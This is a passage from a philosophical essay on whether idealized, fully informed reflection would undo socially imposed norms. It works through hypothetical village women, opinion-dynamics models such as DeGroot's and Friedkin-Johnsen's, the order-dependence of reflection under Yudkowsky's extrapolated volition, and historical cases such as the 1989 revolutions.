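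Nussbaum (2001) applied the idea to women's lives in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*. Her book *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women near Mahabubnagar in southern India who were severely malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. They didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government program to raise their awareness, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. The defender can fairly cite this case. But such a program can also give women hope and one another's company, so facts alone may not explain the change.

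Adapting to circumstances is often harmless or even sensible. If a musician loses her hearing and comes to prefer painting, few people would call her new preference a mistake. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences which other philosophers dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. Ben Colburn argued in 2011 that adaptive preferences are a problem when they result from covert influences, which work only while the person is unaware of them. If Colburn is right, learning how one's preferences formed would dissolve exactly those that deserve suspicion.

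In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader thinks that a preference is a problem when it fails to lead to a flourishing life, and that calling oppressed women less autonomous insults people who are choosing reasonably among poor options. She contrasts her view with those of Nussbaum and Susan Okin, who she thinks portray women as mere victims of backward cultures. Mariam has not adapted her preferences at all, since she follows the custom while still thinking it bad.

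None of these writers gives the defender a reason to discard an attitude just because it came from a public norm. Elster and Colburn object to processes that the person doesn't notice, Bruckner to preferences that she wouldn't endorse on reflection, and Khader to preferences that prevent her from flourishing. An attitude that came from a norm may have any of these faults or none.

### A woman who keeps her approval

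Suppose an extrapolator tells Huda everything about her approval of the custom. She learns that schooling doesn't cause infertility, that her mother's praise shaped her opinion, and that she would probably have opposed the custom if she had grown up in the capital. She vividly imagines the years of school she missed. Then she says, "I know where I got this from. I also got my language and my faith from my mother, and I am keeping those. A girl who comes home at 14 grows close to her family, and I would choose that again."

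Huda's approval passes Brandt's and Bruckner's tests, because she still approves after learning the facts and endorses her approval on reflection. It also passes Colburn's, because its causes are no longer hidden from her. Without independent evidence, insisting that she hasn't really understood would amount to assuming that everyone who understands the custom rejects it.

Her approval might have survived because she sees something good in the custom, or because early learning left an attitude she now looks for reasons to defend. The extrapolator can test this by changing the facts her reason depends on. Suppose she learned that girls who stay at school until 18 are just as close to their families. If she then stopped approving, closeness was her real reason. If she instead cited modesty, and then thrift when she learned that modesty was unaffected too, her approval probably doesn't rest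 on any of the three. She might still have three good reasons and mention them one at a time, so the extrapolator could also remove all three at once and see whether any approval remained.

Widening her options would be another test, especially of whether she resembles the fox. If the fox still left the grapes once he could reach them, he might simply dislike grapes. But *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate place under patriarchy after gaining access to small loans, which should have made them more independent. The essay argues that neither Nussbaum's account nor Harriet Baber's, on which such women choose rationally within tight constraints, explains this well enough. It draws instead on theories of recognition, which hold that people need others to acknowledge their worth. A woman who can earn an income but is respected only as an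 obedient wife still lacks the option of being respected in another role. Her preference may then depend on what her neighbors respect. If it does, an idealization that gave her facts without changing what they respect would leave her preference as it was.

Khader's test could still count against Huda's approval, because a girl who leaves at 14 may lose the chance to earn her own living. But to apply the test, the extrapolator needs a standard of flourishing that doesn't come from what Huda would want when fully informed. Someone with such a standard could judge the custom directly and would hardly need the extrapolation.

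Huda's case also differs from the usual examples of adaptive preferences, because she approves of a rule for other people's daughters as well as of her own life. Even if leaving school was good for her by her own standards, that doesn't show it is good for girls who want to stay. With full information, she would know what those girls want. If she still thought the rule should apply to them, the dispute would be about what girls owe their families, and knowing where her opinion came from wouldn't settle it.

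### The problem of a baseline

To remove the influence of a norm, an extrapolator has to compare Huda with the person she would have been without it. That person would also have grown up somewhere, since someone raised by nobody would have no language and no view about schools. Suppose that Huda is now at −0.6 on the scale used for Salma and Leila, where negative numbers mean accepting the custom. Suppose also that she would be at 0.7 if she had been raised in the capital, and at −0.9 if she had been raised in a stricter village where girls leave at 11. The influence of her own village is then −1.3 compared with the capital and +0.3 compared with the stricter village, although both comparisons use the same facts about her.

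An extrapolator that averaged over many possible upbringings would still have to choose which societies to include. An average over every society that exists today would probably favor keeping girls in school, but an average over every society that has ever existed might not.

Huda's standards for judging the custom also came from her upbringing. She learned from other people that daughters matter, that promises must be kept and that cruelty is wrong. If the extrapolator removed all of this as social influence, no evaluator would remain. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based accounts of well-being, which is that the ends by which we judge how well someone's life goes must not be completely alien to her. A Huda without any social influences would fail that condition, if she could want anything beyond food and warmth at all.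 Connie Rosati raised a related doubt in 1995 about whether a fully informed version of a person would still have the authority to say what is good for her less informed self.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) suggests a further difficulty. We can call a thermometer's reading in direct sunlight inaccurate because the air has a temperature regardless of what the thermometer shows. On many full-information accounts, however, there is no separate fact about the value of schooling that Huda's village could have led her to misread. A defender of these accounts therefore needs another reason to call the village's influence a distortion.

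### Whether an inner attitude is there to find

Ross and Wang question the assumption that removing public pressure would uncover a private attitude. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we attribute beliefs and preferences to people to make sense of what they do, including how they answer questions. Dennett called this the intentional stance. People learn to take this stance toward themselves as they do toward others, and Ross and Wang cite evidence that children take it toward others first. The attributions help people coordinate, and they make a person look somewhat more consistent than she is. On this view, even the most powerful brain scan possible would not find everything we mean by a preference.

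If Ross and Wang are right, an extrapolator can't simply identify people's attitudes and compare them with what they say. In their example, many participants in far-right online forums probably had no definite preferences about the forums' main themes until they found a group in which they could voice and sharpen such preferences. An observer who looked earlier for a hidden opinion might have found only unease. Ross and Wang call the way people form one another's preferences while trying to coordinate "mindshaping", as distinct from "mindreading", which means discovering preferences that people already have.

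Salma, who approves of the custom but wants to agree with her neighbors, might complain about it to her cousins in the city and praise it to her mother-in-law without feeling that she is lying to either. There may be no fact about which conversation expresses her real attitude. An extrapolator could predict both conversations perfectly and still have to decide which to count.

However, this threatens idealization less than it first appears to. Ross and Wang don't deny that people have dispositions, and they allow that choices can reveal a preference nobody has put into words. If a grandmother who praises the custom in public secretly teaches her granddaughter to read, her choices support attributing a contrary preference to her. They also allow purely private beliefs, so she can secretly believe that schooling is harmless. They reject only normative opinions that have no connection to any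 social choice. The extrapolator therefore loses definite answers mainly about people like the young drinker who has never considered whether anyone ought to drink so much. Reflection would have to form an attitude for such people, and how it did so would affect the result.

### Repairing one attitude at a time

People can criticize one norm by relying on others, without a starting point outside all norms. Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Huda can judge the custom by her belief that parents should give each child a fair start, which she also learned in the village. If she notices that her brothers stayed at school until 18, that belief gives her a reason to object. Later she can question her idea of a fair start by relying on something else she believes.

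This seems a good answer to the baseline problem, because it shows that the extrapolator need not calculate what Huda would think without any society. It also explains how knowing one's history can help. If Huda learns that her mother's praise produced her approval, she knows to examine that approval, and her other values can help her decide whether to keep it.

This answer weakens the defender's hope that idealization would clear away the effects of public norms. Gradual repair guarantees only that Huda's attitudes will fit together better, and they can do that in more than one way. She could resolve the conflict over her brothers by wanting girls to stay at school, or by deciding that a fair start means preparing each child for a different life. Some norms also discourage people from questioning them. If Huda learned that a good daughter never weighs her parents' decisions, she has a standing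 reason not to start. Full information would help by giving her examples of good daughters who did weigh them, but she might conclude that they weren't good daughters.

### Letting people choose their influences

Yudkowsky keeps people's effects on one another in the model and would let the extrapolated people judge which of those effects should count. He wants each person's volition to reflect only the desires and traits that the person would want it to reflect. The extrapolator therefore has to answer "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before it can work out what Fred's volition is.

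Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who decides to murder Steve. Fred explains that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The extrapolator examines Fred's mind and its history and finds that Fred hates Steve and made up this justification. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred diminished, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of what Fred wants. The history of the desire matters here because it shows that the desire conflicts with a standard Fred himself accepts.

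This handles some cases better than Brandt's test does. The alcoholic's craving may persist even if he knows every fact about alcohol, but if he wishes he didn't have it, the extrapolator can leave it out. Huda's love for her children is just as resistant to facts, but she would want it to count. She might also keep her mother's example as an influence on her view of the custom and reject the stories a matchmaker told to frighten her.

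But these influences have already shaped the person who chooses among them. Suppose Huda was curious as a child and learned to suppress it. If she judges that curiosity by her loyalty to her mother, it looks like vanity, and she would leave it out. But if she starts from her curiosity, much of the loyalty looks like fear, and she would leave that out instead. Yudkowsky requires the process to be consistent under reflection, meaning that it should consider only what the person would want it to. Either choice could meet that requirement, because the Huda who results would approve of how she made it.

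Joint extrapolation might at least give Huda better material to choose from. If she had grown up further with the rest of humankind, she would have spent time with women who stayed at school as well as those who left. These women could ask her questions that nobody in the village would think to ask, and she could answer them. Brandt's procedure gives her the facts about those women but excludes the influence of admiring one of them.

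## What if people reflect unequally or in a different order?

If Huda spent years reflecting alongside a teacher who stayed at school until 18, each would influence the other. They might end up agreeing, but whether they accepted or rejected the custom could depend on whose views changed more. People differ in how far reflection moves them, how strongly others' views affect them, whose views they heed, and whether they would consent to reflect at all. Giving everyone the same facts doesn't remove these differences.

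People can reflect unequally even if they all get the same amount of time. Suppose that two cousins in the village, Amal and Badia, have been informed, and that each year Amal closes half of the remaining distance to her considered view while Badia closes a tenth. After five years, Amal has come 97 percent of the way and Badia only 41 percent. An extrapolator that stopped there would compare Amal's considered view with a view closer to Badia's old one. It could avoid this by waiting until both had finished, but only if neither cousin affected the other along the way.

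### Whose opinion counts for more

*Reaching a Consensus* (1974), by the statistician Morris DeGroot, describes a simple way for a group to reach a shared opinion. In each round, every member replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, including her own. Her weights add up to 1 and never change. Aghbolagh and colleagues note that the opinions reach a common value under mild assumptions about how people are connected.

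Suppose Huda starts at −0.6 and the teacher at 0.7, where negative numbers again mean accepting the custom. Huda gives her own attitude a weight of 0.9 and the teacher's 0.1. The teacher gives her own 0.7 and Huda's 0.3. After one round, Huda is at −0.47 and the teacher is at 0.31.

Let h be the share that Huda's starting attitude has in the final one, and let t be the teacher's share. The shares must be the same whether we count from the start or from one round later, so h = 0.9h + 0.3t. This gives h = 3t, and since the shares add up to 1, h is 0.75 and t is 0.25. The final attitude is therefore 0.75 × (−0.6) + 0.25 × 0.7, or about −0.28, whereas a plain average of their starting attitudes would be 0.05, slightly against the custom. Huda's starting attitude counts three times as much as the teacher's because she gives the teacher a third of the weight that the teacher gives her.

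One person can also have far more say than anyone else even when everyone is equally open to others. Suppose 100 villagers each give half their weight to themselves and half to a respected matchmaker. She gives half to herself and divides the other half equally among the villagers. By the same kind of calculation, she has half of the say in the final attitude and each villager has 0.5 percent.

Some inequality of this kind is sensible. DeGroot had in mind a committee estimating an unknown quantity, whose members might reasonably give more weight to better-informed colleagues. But the villagers may heed the matchmaker because she arranges their daughters' marriages. If they were fully informed, they would know this was their reason, and some might stop heeding her about the custom. We would need joint extrapolation to find out how many.

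### People who hold on to their own view

Many groups never reach a consensus, however long they talk. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen allowed for this by letting each person stay partly attached to a fixed view:

new yᵢ = (1 − aᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ + aᵢuᵢ

Here yᵢ is person i's attitude, wᵢⱼ is the weight she gives to person j's, and Σⱼ sums over everyone in the group. Her fixed view is uᵢ, and aᵢ is how strongly she is attached to it, from 0 to 1. If nobody has any attachment, this is DeGroot's model. Aghbolagh and colleagues report that later researchers extended the model and validated it in experiments.

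Suppose Huda and the teacher each keep their starting attitude as their fixed view and are otherwise influenced only by each other. If both have an attachment of 0.5, Huda ends at −0.17 and the teacher at 0.27. They still disagree, and their average attitude remains 0.05. But if Huda's attachment is 0.8 and the teacher's is 0.2, Huda ends at −0.54 and the teacher at −0.29. The teacher now accepts the custom, while Huda has hardly moved. Huda's fixed view counts six times as much as the teacher's in the average of their final attitudes.

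This would be less worrying if people held their views as firmly as their reasons warranted. But the teacher may hold her view loosely because she has thought hard about it and knows how she could be wrong. Idealization might correct obstinacy in people who are ashamed of it, but not in those who are proud of it. And the experiments show how real people combine opinions, not how much say each person ought to have.

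### People who refuse to reflect

Some people would not consent to the process. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who believes a diamond is in box A and won't discuss the possibility that it is in box B, but who would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. He calls Fred's wish muddled. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred tells other humans he has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer, because people are too unreliable at guessing each other's deeper wishes and too ready to interfere.

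He applies a different standard to the AI system. If people's extrapolated wishes were that nobody should act on their extrapolated wishes, the system would shut down or replace itself with something else they wanted. So a villager's refusal to reflect would count if she would still refuse after reflecting. That may satisfy someone who objects to what the system might do, but not someone who objects to it working out her wishes at all.

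Leaving her as she is also has a drawback. Suppose one villager completely accepts the custom, at −1, and refuses to reflect. The other 99 start at 0.5 and follow DeGroot's rule, each giving her 1 percent of their weight and the rest to one another. Each round moves them 1 percent of the remaining distance toward her. After 41 rounds they lean toward accepting the custom, and eventually they accept it completely.

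This is hard to believe, because she has offered them no new reason in any round. In the model, an unchanged opinion moves people again each time they hear it. If the 99 each had an attachment of 0.1 to their own starting view, their views would settle at about 0.38, still against the custom. The extrapolator could also record her present attitude as hers and keep it from influencing anyone else. That would respect her refusal but deny her the influence over her neighbors that everyone else has.

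### Two cousins take turns

Suppose now that Amal starts at 0.2 and Badia at −0.1. When either revises, her new attitude becomes 1.5 times the other's current attitude, capped at −1 and 1. Her own earlier attitude has no effect. The extrapolator can have Amal revise first, Badia revise first, or both revise at once. In the table, each cousin revises once per round.

| | Amal first: Amal | Amal first: Badia | Badia first: Amal | Badia first: Badia | Together: Amal | Together: Badia |
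|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Round 1 | −0.15 | −0.23 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| Round 2 | −0.34 | −0.51 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.45 | −0.23 |
| Round 3 | −0.76 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Round 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Round 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.76 | 1.00 |
| Round 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
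| Round 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Both cousins end up completely accepting the custom if Amal goes first, and completely rejecting it if Badia does. If they revise at the same time, they never settle, because from round 6 onward each keeps moving to the position the other has just left.

Amal's starting attitude has no effect when she goes first, because she replaces it before Badia has responded to it. The cousins would still end at −1 if Amal had started at 0.9. After the first revision, both attitudes are on the same side of zero, and they stay there in whatever order the cousins take their later turns. So the only part of the order that matters is who goes first. The first cousin to revise gives up her view, whereas the first person to speak in a norm cascade may influence everyone else.

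In a real cascade, somebody spoke first, and a historian might find out who. Idealized reflection never takes place, so there is no fact about its order, and the extrapolator has to choose one. Although Amal and Badia know everything about the custom and about each other, respond equally strongly, and make no mistakes in reasoning, the choice of who goes first settles what both of them are supposed to value.

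### When order makes no difference

The order doesn't affect the final result if the cousins instead respond as Salma and Leila did in the weaker case, each adding half of the other's attitude to a fixed pull of her own. Suppose Amal's pull is 0.2 and Badia's is −0.1. If Badia goes first, she moves to −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0, and Amal stays at 0.2. If Amal goes first, she drops to 0.15, Badia moves to −0.025, and further turns bring them ever closer to 0.2 and 0. They approach the same result if they revise together. The effect of an early turn fades because each cousin adds her own pull again every time she revises.

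Without the pulls, the order of revision can affect the result even when influence is weak. Suppose that each cousin follows DeGroot's rule and moves halfway toward the other whenever she revises. If they always revise at the same time, they meet at 0.05, the midpoint of their starting attitudes. If they take turns, they end up agreeing at 0 when Amal goes first and at 0.1 when Badia does, because the starting attitude of the cousin who revises second gets twice as much weight. The difference is small, but if the extrapolator counted any attitude above 0 as rejecting the custom, the cousins would count as rejecting it unless Amal went first.

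To know whether order matters, the extrapolator therefore has to find out what people still care about after they hear from others. Someone who judges the custom by what it does to girls has a concern of her own and will keep returning to it. Order is most likely to matter for people who mainly want to agree with others, and disclosure is also most likely to change their values.

### When opinions are evidence

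The order in which a rational person learns evidence doesn't normally affect what they conclude. Suppose Amal learns two facts that bear on whether girls who leave school at 14 are poorer in middle age. If she uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, she reaches the same probability whichever fact she learns first. So if the cousins treated each other's opinions as evidence, they might seem safe from the problem.

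However, order may matter on the equal weight view, which says that a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own. The philosopher Adam Elga set out the view within a Bayesian framework. Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, objects that in this framework, applying the view doesn't commute with learning other evidence, so the result depends on which a person does first.

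When people compromise by simple averaging, their final opinions can depend on whether they compromise before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose Amal thinks it 90 percent likely that girls who leave at 14 are poorer in middle age, and Badia thinks it 10 percent likely. They then read a survey whose results would be nine times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. If the cousins average their estimates first, both move to 50 percent, and reading the survey raises both to 90 percent. If they read the survey first, Amal rises to about 99 percent and Badia to 50 percent, so their average is only about 74 percent.

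The cousins could avoid this by averaging their odds differently, multiplying them together and taking the square root. Amal's odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of the claim and Badia's at 9 to 1 against. If they compromise before reading the survey, they settle on even odds, which the survey raises to 9 to 1. If they read the survey first, Amal's odds become 81 to 1 and Badia's become even, and the compromise is again 9 to 1.

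Gardiner argues in *The Commutativity of Evidence* that someone who compromises with several peers in turn will reach a result that depends on the order of the meetings. Suppose that Huda puts the probability of a claim at 20 percent and moves halfway toward each person she meets. If she meets someone at 80 percent and then someone at 40 percent, she goes to 50 and then to 45. If she meets them in the opposite order, she goes to 30 and then to 55. The last person she meets has the most influence. She can correct this by remembering how many opinions she has already combined, moving halfway toward the first person but only a third of the way toward the second. She then ends at about 47 percent in either order.

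An idealized Huda could easily keep track of all this, or could learn every opinion at once. These order effects come from clumsy ways of combining evidence, and a better reasoner would avoid them. Keeping better track of the evidence wouldn't help Amal and Badia when they respond so strongly to each other, because each is trying to agree with the other rather than to estimate anything.

### The order of one person's experiences

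Order could matter even to someone who reflected alone. Full-information accounts often have a person vividly imagine or experience the lives she is comparing, and she may be unable to take them all in at once. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. As Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 explain in their essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, order enters his argument because he claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

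Suppose Huda experiences two lives, one in which she stays at school and one in which she leaves at age 14. She would rate staying 6 and leaving 7 if she experienced each without having experienced the other. But whichever life she experiences second seems 2 points worse, because she misses the first. If she experiences staying first, she rates it 6 and leaving 5. If she experiences leaving first, she rates it 7 and staying 4. She prefers whichever life came first, although she experiences both in full each time.

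Sobel thinks amnesia is the most plausible remedy. Huda would live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all her memories back at the end, so each life would be fresh when she lived it. But he argues that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the Huda with all the memories might be a poor judge of what each life was like from inside. He also suspects that the procedure could drive a person insane. An extrapolator might stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody who stayed sane through it would be enough like Huda to speak for her.

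Even without the amnesia, Huda's outlook changes over time, and the fully informed versions of her at different times may give conflicting advice. Choosing the version from one moment looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for weighing their wishes against each other. This is much like the extrapolator's problem with Amal and Badia, except that the disagreement is between versions of one person.

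Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks who would be making the comparison. She points out that choosing between a religious life and a secular one, for example, is partly choosing which person to become, with different loves and hates. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone deciding between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity. Rosati argues that to appreciate both fully, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no stable personality with which to prefer either. Any preference she did have might reflect only the personality she took on last.

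Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also thinks Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. An account that required only what she is capable of knowing might escape them. But this more modest account would be less useful to defenders of idealization. If Huda can't take in both lives without losing herself, then limiting her to what she can take in may leave her knowing only one of them from the inside, and somebody has to decide which one.

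### Choosing among idealized selves

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that a fully informed version of a person might value very different things depending on the order in which she learned facts, read books and had experiences, even if she got to all of them eventually. In one of his examples, an altruist discovers that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. He regards reading it as something like brainwashing, but afterwards he would say that it had opened his eyes. Predicting the change accurately doesn't tell him whether his idealized self should have read the novel.

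As with Huda's choice of influences, asking which procedure the idealized person would approve of doesn't help much, since the egoist and the altruist who never opened the novel would each approve of their own. Carlsmith concludes that this test is too easy to pass. The alternative is to ask which procedure the person prefers now, but she may be as undecided about procedures as she is about the custom. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to vote on it using the best method.

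He allows that a person's idealized selves might agree more than this suggests. For example, hardly any of them would want to spend her life eating bricks, whichever books she had read first. Where they disagree, he says no hypothetical self can settle the question, and the person has to decide for herself what to value and which versions of herself to trust.

That may be a good answer for Huda, who could decide whether to meet the city women before or after she talks to her mother about the custom. She would then be responsible for the path she took. It is a much worse answer for Amal and Badia, because no single person has the standing to choose for both. If the extrapolator puts Amal first, it has settled a question between them, and it needs a reason that Amal could accept.

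### Choosing a fair procedure

Having everyone revise at the same time seems fair because nobody gets an early or a late turn. Amal and Badia fail to settle this way because they jump all the way to a new attitude each time. If they moved only a tenth of the way each round, both would end at 1, because Amal's starting attitude of 0.2 is stronger than Badia's of −0.1. This would be a reasonable way to break the tie if the numbers mean the same thing for both cousins, but Badia may be reserved and report strong feelings as weak ones.

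Gradual revision also assumes that the cousins reflect at the same speed. If Amal moved 40 percent of the way in each round and Badia 10 percent, both would end at −1. Amal would have given up most of her view before Badia had properly responded to it. The person who reflects faster loses influence, just as the person who reflects first does, and thinking quickly doesn't seem to justify that. The extrapolator could slow Amal to Badia's speed, but it would then be modelling a fairer exchange than the cousins would actually have.

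The extrapolator could also try many orders and average the results, which gives everyone the same chance of each turn. This works well for the cousins who take turns moving halfway. Their two possible results, 0 and 0.1, average to 0.05, which gives each cousin an equal say. For the cousins who respond strongly, the results are −1 and 1, so the average is neutral, although neither cousin ends up neutral in either order. It would be more accurate to report that half the orders lead to acceptance and half to rejection, but that wouldn't settle what anyone should do. Ten people can take their first turns in more than 3.6 million orders, so the extrapolator would also have to rely on a sample.

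Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest combining different paths of reflection by simulating many versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. The idea builds on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Trading could improve on simply averaging the versions' attitudes, since those that care little about the custom could concede on it in return for something that matters more to them.

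But somebody has to decide which versions get seats. Muehlhauser and crazy88 warn that if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, assigning seats at random might produce "a vote by the mad". No member would have lived every life, so each might also misjudge the others. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think these faults could be acceptable in a method for estimating what someone values, but might be unacceptable in a definition of it.

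Equal weights can't remove order dependence, since Amal and Badia already give each other the same weight and the order still decides the outcome. They can, however, correct unequal influence in DeGroot's model. If everyone revises at the same time, people have equal influence when the weights each person receives, including the weight she gives herself, add up to 1. The matchmaker receives a total of 50.5, and each of the other villagers receives about 0.5. To equalize these totals, the extrapolator would have to overrule the villagers' choices about whom to listen to, and the result might no longer be anything they would have come to think.

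This remedy also assumes that fairness requires giving each person's starting attitude equal weight, but people can be treated as equals without that. A girl of 13 who wants to stay at school has more at stake than her uncle, so one could argue that her attitude should count for more. Yudkowsky insists that the programmers of such a system don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, but he still lets strong and settled wishes count for more than weak and muddled ones.

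The most cautious remedy is to keep only the results that every order produces. Amal and Badia have no such result. But if Badia had started at 0.1 instead of −0.1, the cousins would have completely rejected the custom whether they revised together or in any order. That result would pass the test even though complete acceptance would also be stable, because the test covers only results that people can reach from where they begin. The extrapolator should therefore correct factual mistakes before anyone takes a turn. Otherwise, the story about infertility could decide the outcome, as it did for Salma and Leila.

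Under this remedy, a conclusion fails if even one possible order of reflection doesn't lead to it. That is fair if no order is better than any other, but it favors whatever happens when there is no agreement. Yudkowsky's spread is less strict because it uses probabilities, such as a 30 percent chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow. One could treat the order of reflection as another unknown and say that Amal and Badia each have a 50 percent chance of rejecting the custom.

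As with disagreement, he thinks this spread should weaken the case for making something happen more than the case for preventing it. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80 percent chance of greatly valuing cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, if 80 percent of the possible orders led the village to reject the custom, a system might not treat that as enough reason to abolish it, but might still stop someone from tearing down the only girls' school.

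However, that 80 percent differs from the chance of wanting a banana, which evidence about the person's habits could show to be 20 percent instead. The 80 percent depends on how often the extrapolator samples each order, and there may be no evidence about how often idealized villagers would revise in each order. If the extrapolator sampled more of the orders in which the matchmaker revises late, and so keeps her influence longer, the figure might fall to 60 percent even though no one had learned anything new about the village.

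Yudkowsky recognizes a version of this problem in the choice of a starting procedure, since different procedures might lead to different stable results. He suggests that the system could survey the possible procedures and their results to see whether one is obviously best. The villagers might all agree, for instance, that the matchmaker should not have half the say. But if Amal and Badia must judge who should revise first, and each still wants to agree with the other, their judgment could depend on who considers that question first.

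## In which historical changes would full information have been enough?

The order in which Amal and Badia revise matters because hearing from each other changes what they value. If people in a real society only stop hiding what they already think, the order affects how quickly the old norm falls but not what anyone values. Historical cases can therefore show how often the order affects people's values.

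Suppose that 10 members of a group of 100 openly oppose a norm and another 60 oppose it privately. A few years later, 90 oppose it openly and sincerely, and none of the original 70 has changed sides. Of the 80 new open opponents, 60 already opposed the norm privately and 20 came to oppose it during those years. Someone who could read private attitudes at the start would have found the 60. Whether full information would have produced the other 20 depends on what changed their minds. It probably would have if they only needed to learn a fact, such as what their neighbors thought, but perhaps not if they needed to live for years beside people who had already changed.

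### Eastern Europe in 1989

East Germany looked loyal until shortly before its government fell. In 1989, about 2.3 million people aged 14 to 25, nearly 80 percent of that age group, belonged to the only permitted youth organization, according to the Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen, a German agency for civic education. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, recounts that citizens of Leipzig demonstrated on 13 consecutive Mondays that year, beginning on September 25. More than 300,000 came on November 6, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

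Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) explains why almost nobody expected the East European revolutions of 1989. East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, and this misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. Early in 1990, a polling institute asked East Germans on Kuran's behalf whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise, and 5 percent said they had expected it.

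Their surprise doesn't prove that they had misjudged one another. An East German could have known that his neighbors hated the government and still expected tanks if they protested. About 500,000 people had joined a revolt in 1953, and Soviet troops had helped to crush it. By 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev was unwilling to send troops again. Like the diners who feared their landlord, East Germans needed to know more than one another's attitudes, because their safety also depended on what Moscow would do.

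Communist officials nevertheless worked to keep opinion polls from the public. Kuran quotes a notice in every issue of the Czechoslovak government's polling bulletin, which told researchers that its contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". In 1979, the East German party leader Erich Honecker personally ordered the destruction of most of the party institute's surveys, according to *The Silent Majority in Communist and Post-Communist States*. These officials may have feared the effects of disclosure, but they also kept many harmless things secret.

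Some of the surviving evidence suggests widespread hidden opposition. Kuran cites surveys of travelers from five communist countries, according to which the communist parties would have won at most about a tenth of the vote in free elections. These travelers are not a typical sample, but because their governments allowed them to travel, one might expect them to be more loyal than average.

Other evidence shows attitudes changing during the 1980s. Michael Hofmann writes that early in the decade, when many feared nuclear war, most East Germans approved of their government's efforts to keep talking with the West, and that these efforts temporarily strengthened young people's identification with socialism. In surveys by a youth research institute in Leipzig, about half of apprentices identified strongly with East Germany in 1985, but fewer than a fifth did by October 1988. German History in Documents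 and Images' *Der Direktor des Zentralinstituts für Jugendforschung äußert sich zur zunehmenden Entfremdung* (1988) reproduces a report by the institute's director from a month later. He described a "change of mentality" among the young and thought that adults had probably changed as much or more, though nobody knew exactly how. He also complained that officials still embellished their reports to superiors.

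Much of the hidden opposition was only a few years old when the demonstrations began, so an accurate poll in 1985 would have revealed less opposition than one in 1989. Full information about attitudes in 1985 would therefore not have been enough to predict what people would want four years later.

Hungary has better records, and they show less agreement than the idea of a hidden majority implies. *Murmur and Whispers* (Tokes 1997) reports a national survey from spring 1989, a year before the first free elections. About 63 percent of Hungarians thought a good society needs several competing parties, but 47 percent thought it needs the leading role of the communist party, and 48 percent had confidence in that party. They were also divided about one another's views. Asked what would happen if other parties could compete, 39 percent expected the communists to win a majority and 44 percent expected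 them to be in a minority.

Many of these people may not have had a settled view to reveal. In the same survey, 66 percent thought a good society needs a planned economy and 85 percent thought it needs free economic competition, so at least half must have thought it needs both. In the 1990 election, the communists' two successor parties together won less than 15 percent of the vote. Some Hungarians who expressed confidence in the party in 1989 may have been answering cautiously, and others may have trusted it without wanting to vote for it. But a year of open argument probably changed some minds too.

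Tokes also thinks that party leaders and their organized opponents shaped the outcome in Hungary more than the general public did. The two sides negotiated the transition largely in private. So not every part of 1989 was a norm cascade, even though governments fell within weeks of one another.

The Leipzig demonstrations fit the argument most closely. Most of the private attitudes they revealed already existed by the autumn of 1989. But East Germans' opposition to the government did not extend to everything it had taught, since they still favored state provision long after 1990.

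### Footbinding and genital cutting

Mariam took her daughter out of school because most families would refuse an educated bride. The political scientist Gerry Mackie used similar reasoning in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) to explain two much more harmful customs. Chinese families bound girls' feet tightly to keep them small, which deformed the feet for life. Infibulation is a severe form of female genital cutting that ends with sewing the wound almost closed. Mackie argued that both customs had become conventions tied to marriage, so that no family could safely stop alone.

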